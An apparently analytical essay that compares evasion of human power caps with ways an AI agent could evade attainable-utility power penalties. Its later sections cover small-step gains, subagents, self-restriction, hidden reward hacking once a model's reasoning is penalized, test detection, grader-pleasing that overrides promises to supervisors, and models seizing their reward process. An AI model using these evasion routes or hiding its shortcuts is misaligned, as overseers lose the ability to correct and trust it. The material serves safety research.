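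Ferraz and Finan (2011) used these audits in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* to compare the two groups. They found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less public money than those who could not.

Second-term mayors may differ in other ways, since they have more experience and have already won twice. Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and the gap remained. It was larger where voters had less information and courts were less likely to punish corruption, so local media and courts may limit the damage.

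This is strong evidence that a term limit weakens voters' hold over politicians in their last term. It doesn't show that Brazil would have less corruption without the limit. Abolishing it would give every mayor a reason to seek re-election, but some might stay long enough to control the local press and courts, a risk that comparing first and second terms can't measure.

### Indian land reform and poverty

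The main aim of land ceilings was to help poor rural families. Besley and Burgess (2000), in *Land Reform, Poverty Reduction, and Growth*, tested whether Indian land reforms did so, using data on the 16 main states from 1958 to 1992. They counted the reform laws each state had passed and compared the count with rural poverty four years later. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for events, such as a national recession, that affected every state in the same year.

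Poverty fell further in states that had passed more land reform laws. But when Besley and Burgess separated the laws by type, they found that ceilings had no clear effect. The gains came from tenancy reform, which gave tenants more secure rights to the land they farmed, and from laws that abolished the intermediaries who collected rent and taxes from farmers. If they had grouped all the laws together, ceilings would have appeared to reduce poverty too.

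One likely reason is that the ceilings redistributed only about 1.5 percent of the country's cropland. The count of laws also gives equal weight to ceilings that officials enforced and ceilings they ignored. The result therefore shows that India's ceilings, as the states carried them out, did little for the poor, but not that a well-enforced ceiling would fail. The benefits of land reform may also fade. Deininger, Jin and Nagarajan, in *Land Reforms, Poverty Reduction, and Economic Growth*, found that its observed impact in India seemed to decline over time.

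### The Philippine ceiling and farm output

The Philippines redistributed far more land. A 1988 law limited each landowner to 5 hectares (about 12 acres), plus up to 3 hectares for each child who was at least 15 and worked the land. The government gave the surplus to landless people and small farmers, who could not sell or lease it for ten years. By the mid-2000s it had redistributed about 80 percent of the targeted land.

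Average farm size fell from 2.85 hectares in 1981 to 2.01 in 2002, a drop of 30 percent. Output per farm worker fell by almost 12 percent between 1989 and 1993, but by 2005 it was 17 percent higher than in 1989. Seeds and the wider economy, among other things, were also changing, so we can't tell the ceiling's effect from these figures alone.

Adamopoulos and Restuccia (2019), in *Land Reform and Productivity*, used a model to isolate that effect. In the model, farmers differ in skill, and a farm's output depends on its farmer's skill $s$ and on the combined amount of land and labor $x$. Leaving out differences between crops, the relationship is

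$$\text{output}=s^{0.3}\,x^{0.7}.$$

Suppose two farmers have 10 units of land and labor between them, and their skill levels are 9 and 1. Total output is highest, at 10, when the better farmer uses nine units. If a cap leaves them with five units each, output falls to about 9.05, almost 10 percent less, because the weaker farmer uses more of the land and labor.

Before the reform, some skilled Filipino farmers had too little land, so redistributing land to them could have raised output. But the government chose recipients who had little or no land, regardless of skill. Adamopoulos and Restuccia fitted the model to a 1984–85 survey of farms in one province and simulated three versions of the reform.

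| Simulated version | Change in average farm size | Change in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| As carried out, with 80 percent of farms above the ceiling keeping their size | −34% | −17% |
| Full enforcement | −41% | −27% |
| Full enforcement, but a market allocates the surplus land | −10% | −6% |

The comparison suggests that the ceiling itself caused only a small part of the loss. Most of it came from how the government assigned the land and from the ban on transfers, which stopped better farmers from renting more. The results also suggest that evasion does not always make a cap worse. Some large farms kept their size through sham sales to relatives and others through lawful family arrangements, and in the model these exceptions reduced the loss of output.

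These effects are simulated and cover only the immediate impact. However, Adamopoulos and Restuccia also compared changes in productivity at real farms and found that farms affected by the reform did worse than those that were not. They cite earlier research by Ghatak and Roy, which found that ceilings lowered farm productivity in India too.

The reform may have helped the poor even though it lowered output. In the simulation of the reform as carried out, the share of landless workers fell by 20 percentage points, and real wages rose by 23 percent because fewer people were looking for farm work. Adamopoulos and Restuccia estimated how much the ceiling reduced output, but they did not measure poverty, so their study doesn't show whether the ceiling was worth that loss.

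### Position limits, manipulation and price swings

Dumas (2025), in *Consumer Protection Position Limits*, argues that limits on commodity positions stop financial firms from hoarding contracts and help keep food and fuel affordable for households.

The case for position limits is strongest in the spot month. Even the Cato Institute's *No Theory No Evidence No Problem*, which criticizes limits, accepts that a trader with a large enough position can corner a market. A trader who obeys the spot-month limit can't do this alone.

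This reasoning is hard to check against data because corners are rare. A decade without one may mean that the limits worked or that nobody would have tried even without them. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, complained in a keynote address to the EnergyRisk Summit that the agency relied on two old episodes, in silver and natural gas, to justify limits on 28 commodities. Those episodes do show that large positions can be dangerous, but they are weak evidence about the other 26 markets.

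The evidence that limits keep prices steady in other months is weak. When the limits on corn, soybean and wheat contracts in Chicago went up in 2005, the number of open contracts rose sharply, partly for other reasons, but price volatility changed little. Sanders and Irwin (2014) studied the daily positions of one large index fund in 13 farm markets. They found no link between its trading and market returns, and concluded that new limits were unnecessary. But an index fund buys to follow a published formula, so its record is weak evidence about the effects of a trader who wants to squeeze the sellers.

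A review published by House Agriculture Committee Republicans found that every study of large speculative positions and prices had drawbacks and none was conclusive. This is a reason to doubt broad limits, but it isn't evidence that they have no effect.

Critics also argue that limits make markets thinner, with fewer people ready to trade near the current price. The best evidence comes from a related cap, on the size of a single order. In 2018 an exchange raised this cap from 2,500 contracts to 10,000 in some American farm markets but not in others. Peng, Hu and Robe found in *Maximum order size and market quality* (2024) that traders then offered to buy and sell far more at the best available prices. The gap between the best buying and selling prices narrowed, and volatility stayed fairly stable. A looser position limit might have a different effect, because a trader can place large orders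 without holding a large position for long.

New markets are especially vulnerable to tight limits. When a contract has only four active traders, each is likely to hold a large share of it, and a tight limit can drive one away. European exchanges complained in FESE's *ESMA Consultation* that limits had been a "substantial barrier" to new and little-traded contracts, because EU rules covered every commodity derivative on a trading venue. The exchanges earn money from trading, so they had an interest in looser rules. But CMS's *ESMA* (2020) reports that the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, also proposed concentrating the limits on the most important contracts. EU lawmakers narrowed the scope of the limits the following year.

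### Whether caps favor those who can avoid them

If honest actors obey a cap and skilled ones avoid it, the cap may shift power toward the skilled actors. This can happen only if the two groups are rivals, so that one gains when the other holds back.

The surcharge on large banks could work this way, because a bank's score depends on its share of worldwide totals. Suppose an honest bank has 2.25 percent of the total on every indicator, for a score of 225. If other banks shrink their positions at year-end and the totals for the ten year-end indicators fall by 10 percent, the honest bank's score rises to about 247. It moves up a bucket and must hold more capital, although it has not grown. Garcia and colleagues did not measure how many banks had to hold more capital for this reason.

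There is better evidence that term limits bind some leaders more than others. Ginsburg and colleagues found that, among leaders who reached a limit, 15 of the 160 who had taken office in a democracy overstayed (9 percent), compared with 56 of the other 192 (29 percent). Limits were therefore less reliable in countries where elections were also less able to remove leaders. This makes the burden uneven, but it doesn't transfer power from leaders who comply to leaders who overstay, because they govern different countries.

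Politicians within a country do compete with each other. In the Philippines, a House member with a willing wife or son could keep the seat in the family, while one without a suitable relative lost it. Term limits may have favored established families over politicians who rose alone, but Querubin's results don't separate the two groups. In the United States, private equity firms avoided merger filings more often than publicly traded companies did. A buyer that can close a deal without a 30-day wait has an advantage if the seller is in a hurry, but Asil and colleagues did not measure whether private equity firms won more deals by avoiding filings.

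## The same kinds of evasion under an AI power penalty

An agent trained under a power penalty gains from evasion for the same reason a company under a merger rule does, because evasion lets it benefit from extra power without being penalized. Whether the agent can evade the penalty depends on the formula. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Some human methods of evasion fail against that formula, but others work with almost no change.

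### Small steps

The buyer of ten veterinary firms never had to file in the United States because each purchase was below the threshold. AUP also measures power one step at a time, and any power the agent has already gained becomes part of the baseline for the next step.

Suppose an agent can raise its attainable values by 10, either in one action or in several smaller ones. The table shows the total penalty under four formulas, where $x$ is the size of each change.

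| Penalty per action | One gain of 10 | Ten gains of 1 | A hundred gains of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $x$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squared: $x^2$ | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Free zone: nothing up to 1, then $x-1$ | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root: $\sqrt{x}$ | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 |

Under a linear penalty, the penalties for several small gains add up to the penalty for one large gain, so the designer doesn't need a look-back rule. Splitting a gain into steps reduces the total penalty only if the penalty ignores small changes or rises faster than the gain. A designer might choose a squared penalty to discourage drastic actions, but the total penalty for a gain of 10 in $n$ equal steps is then only $100/n$, which a patient agent can make as small as it likes. A square-root penalty has the opposite fault, because the agent minimizes its total penalty by making the whole gain in one step.

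AUP's basic penalty is linear, but as Overman and Bayati explain, the original version divides it by a scaling term, such as the total of the attainable values after doing nothing. An agent that raises this total from 10 to 20 in one action gets a penalty of 10/10, or 1. If it takes ten equal steps, the penalties add up to 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19, or about 0.72, because the divisor grows with each step. The penalty for going from 10 to 100 is 9 in one action but only about 2.3 in 90 equal steps. A fixed divisor would remove the advantage of taking smaller steps.

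A designer could also imitate a look-back rule by comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* rejected that baseline partly because it would penalize the agent again at each step for the effects of a single action.

### Timing

Banks lowered their surcharges by shrinking for a few days at year-end. AUP penalizes the agent at every step rather than on a reporting date, so this method has no direct counterpart.

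Overman and Bayati built a version of the penalty for language-model agents. The penalty's weight rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, so that the long-run share of harmful actions stays near a target. In their coding test, the target was 5 percent. Each harmless choice lowered the weight by up to 0.015 and each harmful one raised it by 0.285, so nineteen harmless choices could cancel out one harmful choice. An agent that knew this could behave well until the weight was low and then do something drastic. The test did not cover that strategy because the researchers assigned the harmful instructions at random. They acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

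### Armstrong's subagent argument

An Indian landowner over the ceiling could register a field in a servant's name. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that an agent under AUP could do something similar by building a subagent. His argument has four premises:

1. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve. Another system's abilities count only if the agent could make use of them.
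2. The task reward doesn't depend on who does the work. The agent can profit from a subagent's power much as a fund with a swap profits from shares that a bank owns.
3. Doing nothing is free. Once the subagent is running, the agent can stand still forever and pay no penalty, whatever the subagent does.
4. The agent can build the subagent without changing its own attainable values. It does this by programming the subagent to help or hinder it just enough to keep those values level.

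The warehouse robot from the earlier example delivers parcels, and its auxiliary goals are tidying and charging. Taking control of the other robots would give it a task reward of 8 but a penalty of 6, for a net score of 2, so it chooses the normal route, which scores 4.5.

Suppose the robot can build a second robot, B. The first robot programs B to hold it to its old values if it ever starts tidying or charging, and otherwise to deliver parcels by any means.

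| Stage | First robot's attainable values (tidying, charging) | B's attainable values (tidying, charging) | Penalty on the first robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building B | 10, 6 | None | 0 |
| B starts work | 10, 6 | 9, 5 | 0 |
| B controls the other robots | 10, 6 | 16, 12 | 0 |
| B controls a second warehouse | 10, 6 | 40, 30 | 0 |

By the third stage, the first robot has its reward of 8 with no penalty. Building B is worthwhile if it reduces the robot's total by less than 3.5, the difference between 8 and the 4.5 it would get by the normal route.

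This evasion works only if B does not take orders from the first robot. If the first robot could tell B to charge vehicles, B's whole fleet would count toward the first robot's attainable value for charging. AUP therefore counts a front that takes orders from the first robot but misses one that pursues the same task independently. Commodity regulators make a similar distinction when they let a fund operator leave positions that an independent manager controls out of its total.

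In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot must reach a button at the end of a long corridor. Certain squares along the way would give it a permanent ability to teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful. The penalty makes the robot zigzag so that it always stays two moves from the nearest of these squares. If it can build a subagent, it does so and then stands still while the subagent teleports to the button. This is worthwhile whenever the walk would take at least three turns longer than building the subagent.

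*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that an agent can use a subagent to bypass a penalty on increases in its own abilities, but not a penalty on decreases. AUP penalizes both, so the warehouse robot would still be penalized if it let B take it apart for spare parts.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. While B is unfinished, the agent might be able to reprogram it to charge vehicles, which would raise the agent's attainable value for that goal and trigger the penalty. With hundreds of auxiliary goals, B would have to keep the agent's attainable value for all of them unchanged at once. Armstrong answers that the agent can fix B's program in place before B is able to move. The penalty also doesn't have to reach zero, since the agent gains whenever using B incurs a smaller penalty than acting alone. These replies show that the evasion is possible in simple worlds,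 but not how hard it would be in a complicated one.

### Turner's reply

In 2020 Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task, reasoning that an agent seeks power to do better at that task. The warehouse robot would then be penalized for any increase in the deliveries it could achieve. A trick that keeps the robot's ability to tidy and charge the same still lets it become far better at delivering parcels, but Turner's version would penalize that improvement directly.

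One possible gap is that the agent maximizes its task reward minus the penalty, rather than the task reward alone. Turner closed it with a short proof. Let $V_R(s)$ be the most task reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onward, and let $V_{\text{AUP}}(s)$ be the most it could collect after penalties. A penalty is never negative, so every course of action earns at least as much before penalties as after them. Therefore

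$$V_{\text{AUP}}(s)\le V_R(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

If the robot could deliver at most 20 parcels, it can't score more than 20 after penalties either, so limiting $V_R$ also limits $V_{\text{AUP}}$. Turner made three further changes. The penalty leaves out the reward from the current step, so the robot isn't penalized just for delivering a parcel. The penalty also applies only to gains, and each gain is divided by what the robot would lose by doing nothing for one step, so that the penalty still matters when the gain is small.

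Ofer, another participant in the discussion, first pointed out that this version has a loophole too, and Armstrong described how an agent could use it. Suppose building B is close to the best way to deliver parcels, and the first robot can finish it at step 10. It programs B to keep both robots idle for one step if B is ready on time, but to start immediately if B is a step late. At each stage of the work, the robot's alternatives are to continue or to pause:

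- If it continues, B is ready at step 10 and starts delivering at step 11.
- If it pauses once, B is ready at step 11 and starts delivering at step 11.

The robot can make the same deliveries either way, so continuing incurs no penalty. After B starts, the first robot does nothing, which also incurs no penalty. This works because attainable value is a forecast that assumes the best possible choices from now on. A robot that can build B tomorrow is therefore already almost as able as one that builds it today, and the programmed delay removes the small remaining difference.

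The underlying problem can arise without a second robot. Under the original penalty, the warehouse robot could fit itself with a lock that kept its tidying and charging at 10 and 6, and then take over the fleet to deliver parcels. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change what it is formally able to do. *Low impact agency* likewise calls the subagent a symptom of a more general issue.

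Turner largely accepted this objection but did not think it was fatal. Earlier objections to AUP had pointed to design mistakes he could fix, and he thought a better definition of inaction might resolve this one too. That record is weak evidence, because this objection had already survived his other repairs. He tested the revised penalty only in the off-switch gridworld, where the agent could not build subagents. It disabled the switch at penalty weights of 0.125 or below.

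### Counting copies as one agent

A designer could try to copy the attribution rules that legal systems use against fronts by adding B's abilities to the first robot's. But it is hard to determine what B can do. Armstrong compares such a subagent to a rolling boulder. A robot whose program rules out pressing a button can't choose to press it, just as a boulder can't choose to press one as it rolls past. Penalizing the first robot for everyone's abilities would avoid the question, but would also give it a reason to keep people from becoming more capable.

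Attribution is even harder when an AI system can copy itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI system that spawns 17 copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection and enlists several other companies' models. They ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or 18. A human has one body, but AI systems can copy themselves, merge and vanish, and even a single conversation can move between computer chips around the world.

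The answer affects the size of the penalty. Suppose ten copies of a model each rent one server.

| How the designer counts | Servers counted for each copy | Total counted |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy separately, if no copy can use another's server | 1 | 10 |
| Each copy separately, if every copy can use all ten | 10 | 100 |
| All ten copies as one agent | Not applicable | 10 |
| Only the copy that organized the rentals, if it can't use the others' servers | 1 | 1 |

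The second row has the same fault as the 10 percent rule for commodity traders, under which one contract can count in full against ten owners. The first row would produce no penalty if the free zone were one server.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an AI system's action to a responsible human. Thick identity identifies a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that a legal penalty can change its behavior. To provide both, they propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Only actions carrying its secure digital certificate would count as its own, and its managing AI could give other systems limited permission to use the certificate.

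The certificate would establish thin identity directly, because it would lead back to the owners, but thick identity would have to develop over time. AI managers need money and computing power for almost any goal, so they would have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. An A-corp that shared control carelessly would lose its resources and fail. This is a prediction, as nobody has yet observed a market of such companies.

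Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp for legal liability, but a power penalty could also use it as a unit, counting together everything that systems using one certificate can do. This would group the ten copies together, however they divided the servers. It would miss a copy that worked without the certificate, and an owner could split power between two A-corps unless an attribution rule joined them. A test of shared goals would include even Armstrong's independent subagent, which a test based on orders would miss. But officials can look up a certificate far more easily than they can establish an AI system's goals.

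### Penalizing a sign of the behavior

The naval treaties limited tonnage because nobody could measure fighting strength, and designers then built stronger ships within the limits. AUP's auxiliary goals allow a similar kind of evasion. A warehouse robot penalized only for changes in its ability to tidy and recharge could gain access to the company's bank accounts without penalty, as long as the money didn't help with either goal. Adding more goals leaves fewer ways to gain power without penalty, but each one also makes ordinary work more likely to be penalized.

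*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives evidence on what happened when Google penalized a sign of bad behavior. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its answers. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts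 rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. That silence made the problem harder to monitor, because anyone reading the reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming rarer.

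Google's run did not test a power penalty. A model can easily leave a word out of its reasoning, whereas changing an attainable value may require building or disabling something. The result is most relevant to penalties that rely on what an agent reports about itself, such as its estimate of how much power a plan would give it. The closest human case is a navy that reports its own tonnage to rivals who have no inspectors.

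### Whether trained models find loopholes

Armstrong's examples show what a clever agent could do, but not whether training would produce one that does it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They simulated 32 real sets of regulations without the amendments that had closed known loopholes, then trained a language model to score well under the remaining rules. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61 percent of the ones those amendments had closed.

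In one simulation, the model earned points for flying to a destination as cheaply as possible. It recommended buying a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the destination and getting off at the layover. It also advised carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from these bookings, which would make the practice harder for the airline to detect. The plan matched nine of the ten rules that had been missing from the simulation.

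Training accounts for only part of the result. The same model, sampled many times without training, recovered 54 percent of the real loopholes. In a separate set of rules from fictional worlds, sampling found 61 percent of the loopholes and training only 52 percent. The model may have read about some of the real loopholes, and it could evidently guess many others. For a designer who has to anticipate evasion, where the model got an idea matters less than the fact that it proposed it.

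Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the rules by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found. A heavier weight can't deter an action that the penalty doesn't count, because the penalty for that action stays at zero. Raising AUP's weight likewise can't deter an action that leaves the agent's own attainable values unchanged.

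The researchers also added a new rule after each successful exploit. In five simulations of 100 rounds each, scores peaked early but new loopholes kept appearing, and later ones often used the old method, reworded to fit the new rule. Another AI model acted as referee in these simulations, and none of the rules was a power penalty.

An agent with access to the code or data that produces the penalty might also change the penalty itself, as presidents have changed term limits. Neither a linear formula nor a better choice of goals would prevent that.

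| Form of evasion | Legal repair | Counterpart in a power penalty | Has anyone tested the counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Look-back rule | A linear penalty with no free zone and a fixed divisor | Not against deliberate splitting |
| Shrinking on the reporting date | Averages over the year | A charge at every step | Yes for off-switches and side effects, but not against deliberate timing |
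| Fronts | Rules on payment, benefit or shared aims | A charge for ability at the agent's own task | Only in an off-switch gridworld without subagents |
| Many separate entities | Ownership and direction tests | One total for all copies that share a certificate | No |
| Shifting to what the measure leaves out | A broader measure | More varied auxiliary goals | Random goals worked in small gridworlds |
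| False reports | Inspection | A measure that doesn't rely on the agent's own account | Google's run showed the danger of penalizing written reasoning, but did not test this repair |
| Changing the cap | Independent courts; harder amendment | Keeping the penalty's code and data out of the agent's reach | Not in the AUP experiments |

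## Differences between legal caps and penalties inside an AI's objective

The history of human caps suggests a simple argument against relying on power penalties:

1. Capable actors have often evaded caps on their power.
2. They could do so because of how lawmakers built the caps. A cap limits something countable, which is never quite the same as power, and it leaves the actor wanting power as much as before.
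3. Designers build power penalties in the same way.
4. Capable AI systems will therefore evade power penalties.

Capable actors have often evaded caps, but about four in five leaders who reached a term limit left on time. At most, this record suggests that some capable AI systems would evade a penalty some of the time. That could still be too often for a system that runs as thousands of copies.

People evade some caps on power because the caps are badly drafted, and others because no one enforces them. The Washington treaty set no total for cruisers, and US merger rules don't account for investment vehicles that share a manager. Better drafting could have closed both gaps. But President Bukele of El Salvador did not need a drafting flaw to get around his term limit, because his allies had replaced the judges who could have enforced it. A penalty in an AI's objective is more likely to share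 the drafting problem than the enforcement problem, since a formula has no enforcer who might decide not to act.

The claim that penalties resemble legal caps is the weakest step in the argument. Both limit power through something countable, which is the source of the loopholes in Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP). But a legal cap applies to people who already have their own ambitions, whereas training helps form an AI system's aims. A penalty could therefore be much stronger than a cap, depending on what the system learns.

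### Detection and testing

During training, a power penalty is calculated for every action, so no official has to discover a breach. A fine must be large enough to make up for the breaches that the enforcer misses or leaves unpunished. A power penalty doesn't have to be larger for that reason, provided its formula counts the change in power.

The advantage may end with training. Developers use the score to adjust the model, but the finished model can run without anyone calculating the score again. It then avoids power only to the extent that training made it inclined to.

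Developers can also run experiments that legislatures cannot. No one can rerun the 1920s with a different treaty definition of a cruiser, but a developer can train the same model under two penalty formulas, give thousands of copies the same opportunity to evade the penalty, and retrain the model if any do. If a model evades the penalty in one run out of 1,000, testers have about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 independent runs.

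That figure assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives hand-picked examples of models that recognized a test and adjusted their answers. In one example, gpt-5.5 saw that users preferred one style of code and the process scoring its work favored another. It took the contrast for a test and wrote in the style the users preferred.

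Looking inside the model may help where tests don't, and courts have no equivalent way to examine a president's intentions. Højmark and colleagues cite work by the AI company Anthropic that used a monitor to read the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

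### Why people obey without a threat

Law mostly takes motives as given. A fine changes what a company gains from a merger but not how much it wants to dominate its market. Still, fear of punishment isn't the only reason people obey the law.

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later, about how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the authorities were legitimate, and so felt obliged to obey them, reported fewer offenses, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. These were ordinary residents describing mostly minor offenses, so the result may not extend to a hedge fund or to a president who controls the army.

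The unwritten two-term custom restrained American presidents, who are closer to the actors that caps on power usually concern. It lasted only partly because presidents restrained themselves. Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880, more than three years after leaving office, but the Republican convention nominated James Garfield instead. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom, and voters re-elected him. A custom that many people share can restrain a leader who doesn't share it, but only while those people still care about it.

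A power penalty could in principle do more than law or custom by producing a system that doesn't want excess power. Such a system would not try to gain excess power through subagents or in small steps, because it would not value that power. But the same training could produce a system that wants a high score and avoids power only because power lowers the score. As long as the penalty applied and covered every route to power, nobody could tell the two systems apart by watching them.

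### An experiment on pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research developed a way to separate these two motives. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

Their method changes those beliefs and measures whether the model's behavior changes with them. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards a compact way of writing lists in code, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards loops and users prefer the compact style. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

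It mattered that the two parties had opposing preferences, because when the documents in early trials gave only one party's preference, models tended to assume that other parties agreed. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the models but showed the user-pleasing model slightly favoring the grader.

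They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. In 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The versions differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

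| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent figure was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. They showed that it would mostly stop breaking them if it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

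The trend toward the grader was clear in some coding tests but weak or mixed in others. The researchers concluded that the change did not happen because later versions had absorbed the documents better, but they could not rule out that the documents favored one party in some way they had missed. Safety training might also have changed the results.

Højmark and colleagues' findings suggest how a power penalty could fail, though they did not test one. A model trained under AUP might learn only that graders deduct points for power. It would then behave well in training and in any test it mistook for training, but if it later concluded that nobody was calculating the penalty, it would have no reason to avoid gaining power. A wider range of training tasks might not help, because a model that predicts the grader correctly scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims, so the training process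 has nothing to correct.

The same method could test for this. Developers could lead one copy of the penalized model to believe that graders deduct points for power but developers want it to gain power, and another copy to believe that graders reward power but developers want it to avoid power. A model that had come to avoid power for its own sake should avoid it in both cases. A model that gained power whenever it expected a reward would have learned only to please the grader.

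### Judges, rivals and control of the formula

The people who apply a legal cap can interpret it in light of its purpose, as the trial judge did with the hedge fund's swaps in the CSX case. No one interprets the AUP penalty this way as it is calculated. If the attainable values don't change, the penalty is zero, even if anyone watching could see that the robot had taken over the warehouse. Developers can play the judge's role between training runs by rewriting the formula, but they must first notice the problem, and by then the model may have learned to avoid the penalty.

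Legal caps are also defended by other people who lose when a cap is broken. Protesters defeated most of the failed attempts to loosen term limits, and rival navies built ships in response to Japan's. An agent's objective contains no other party with a similar reason to resist. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes creating such resistance outside the agent. It would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy, and it would back up a penalty without fixing the penalty's formula.

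The penalty may also depend on the agent's own estimates. Nobody can calculate attainable values exactly in a complicated environment, so a neural network has to estimate them. If training for a higher score can also change that network, training will push the network to underestimate the agent's power, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone. Designers can reduce this risk by training the estimator separately, but the agent's actions may still affect the data it receives.

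An agent that can edit its own objective resembles an incumbent who can amend the constitution. Whether it would use that ability depends on its motive. A system that valued having little power would have a reason to keep the penalty, since it would see that deleting it would lead it to gain more power. A reward-seeker would delete the penalty because it would expect higher scores without it. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, a reward-seeking model may try to seize the process that produces its rewards.

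Copying and speed make each of these weaknesses worse. If 10,000 copies of a model run for one day, they have about 27 years of combined working time to find a loophole, and they can share what they learn. American regulators, by comparison, needed more than 12 years to extend position limits to equivalent swaps. Copying can also help developers, who can retrain one copy and replace the rest with it if they still control every copy.

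### Proposals to cap AI from outside

Several recent proposals would limit AI systems from outside, as merger rules limit companies. People outside the system would write the rule, interpret it and check compliance. The record of caps on human institutions therefore applies more directly to these proposals than to a power penalty inside an AI's objective.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose ceilings on agency, which they treat as separate from intelligence. They would measure how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it works without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal. Small programs called probes would estimate these qualities from the model's internal activity, and developers could use the same signals to increase or decrease each quality. Regulators could forbid the development or use of systems above a set level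 of agency. Insurers could also impose a graduated charge on owners by setting higher premiums for systems with more agency.

Boddy and Joseph argue that a system would find it harder to fool such probes than to fool someone judging its outputs, but they have not yet tested the approach. Their ceiling would also limit how a system pursues its goals rather than how much it controls, so a system that gave up easily and often asked for instructions could still run a country's power grid.

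An AI's duty to obey the law would combine an outside rule with a trained disposition. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder has AI agents research the market, design the product and pitch to investors. An agent that collects data from websites may break their terms of service, and one that writes very optimistic forecasts may mislead investors. The agents are not legal persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what they did on their own.

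Kolt discusses one response, "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. A system that had learned how lawyers interpret rules might read a cap in light of its purpose, which AUP's formula cannot do. But if it followed the law only to please a grader, it would have the same weakness as the late version of o3. Kolt also expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern them.

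### OpenAI's proposed limit and the dispute over its measure

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a cap on the capabilities of AI models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in a post for "common limits" that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

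They suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}.$$

Better prediction lowers a model's loss, so the cap would set a minimum loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

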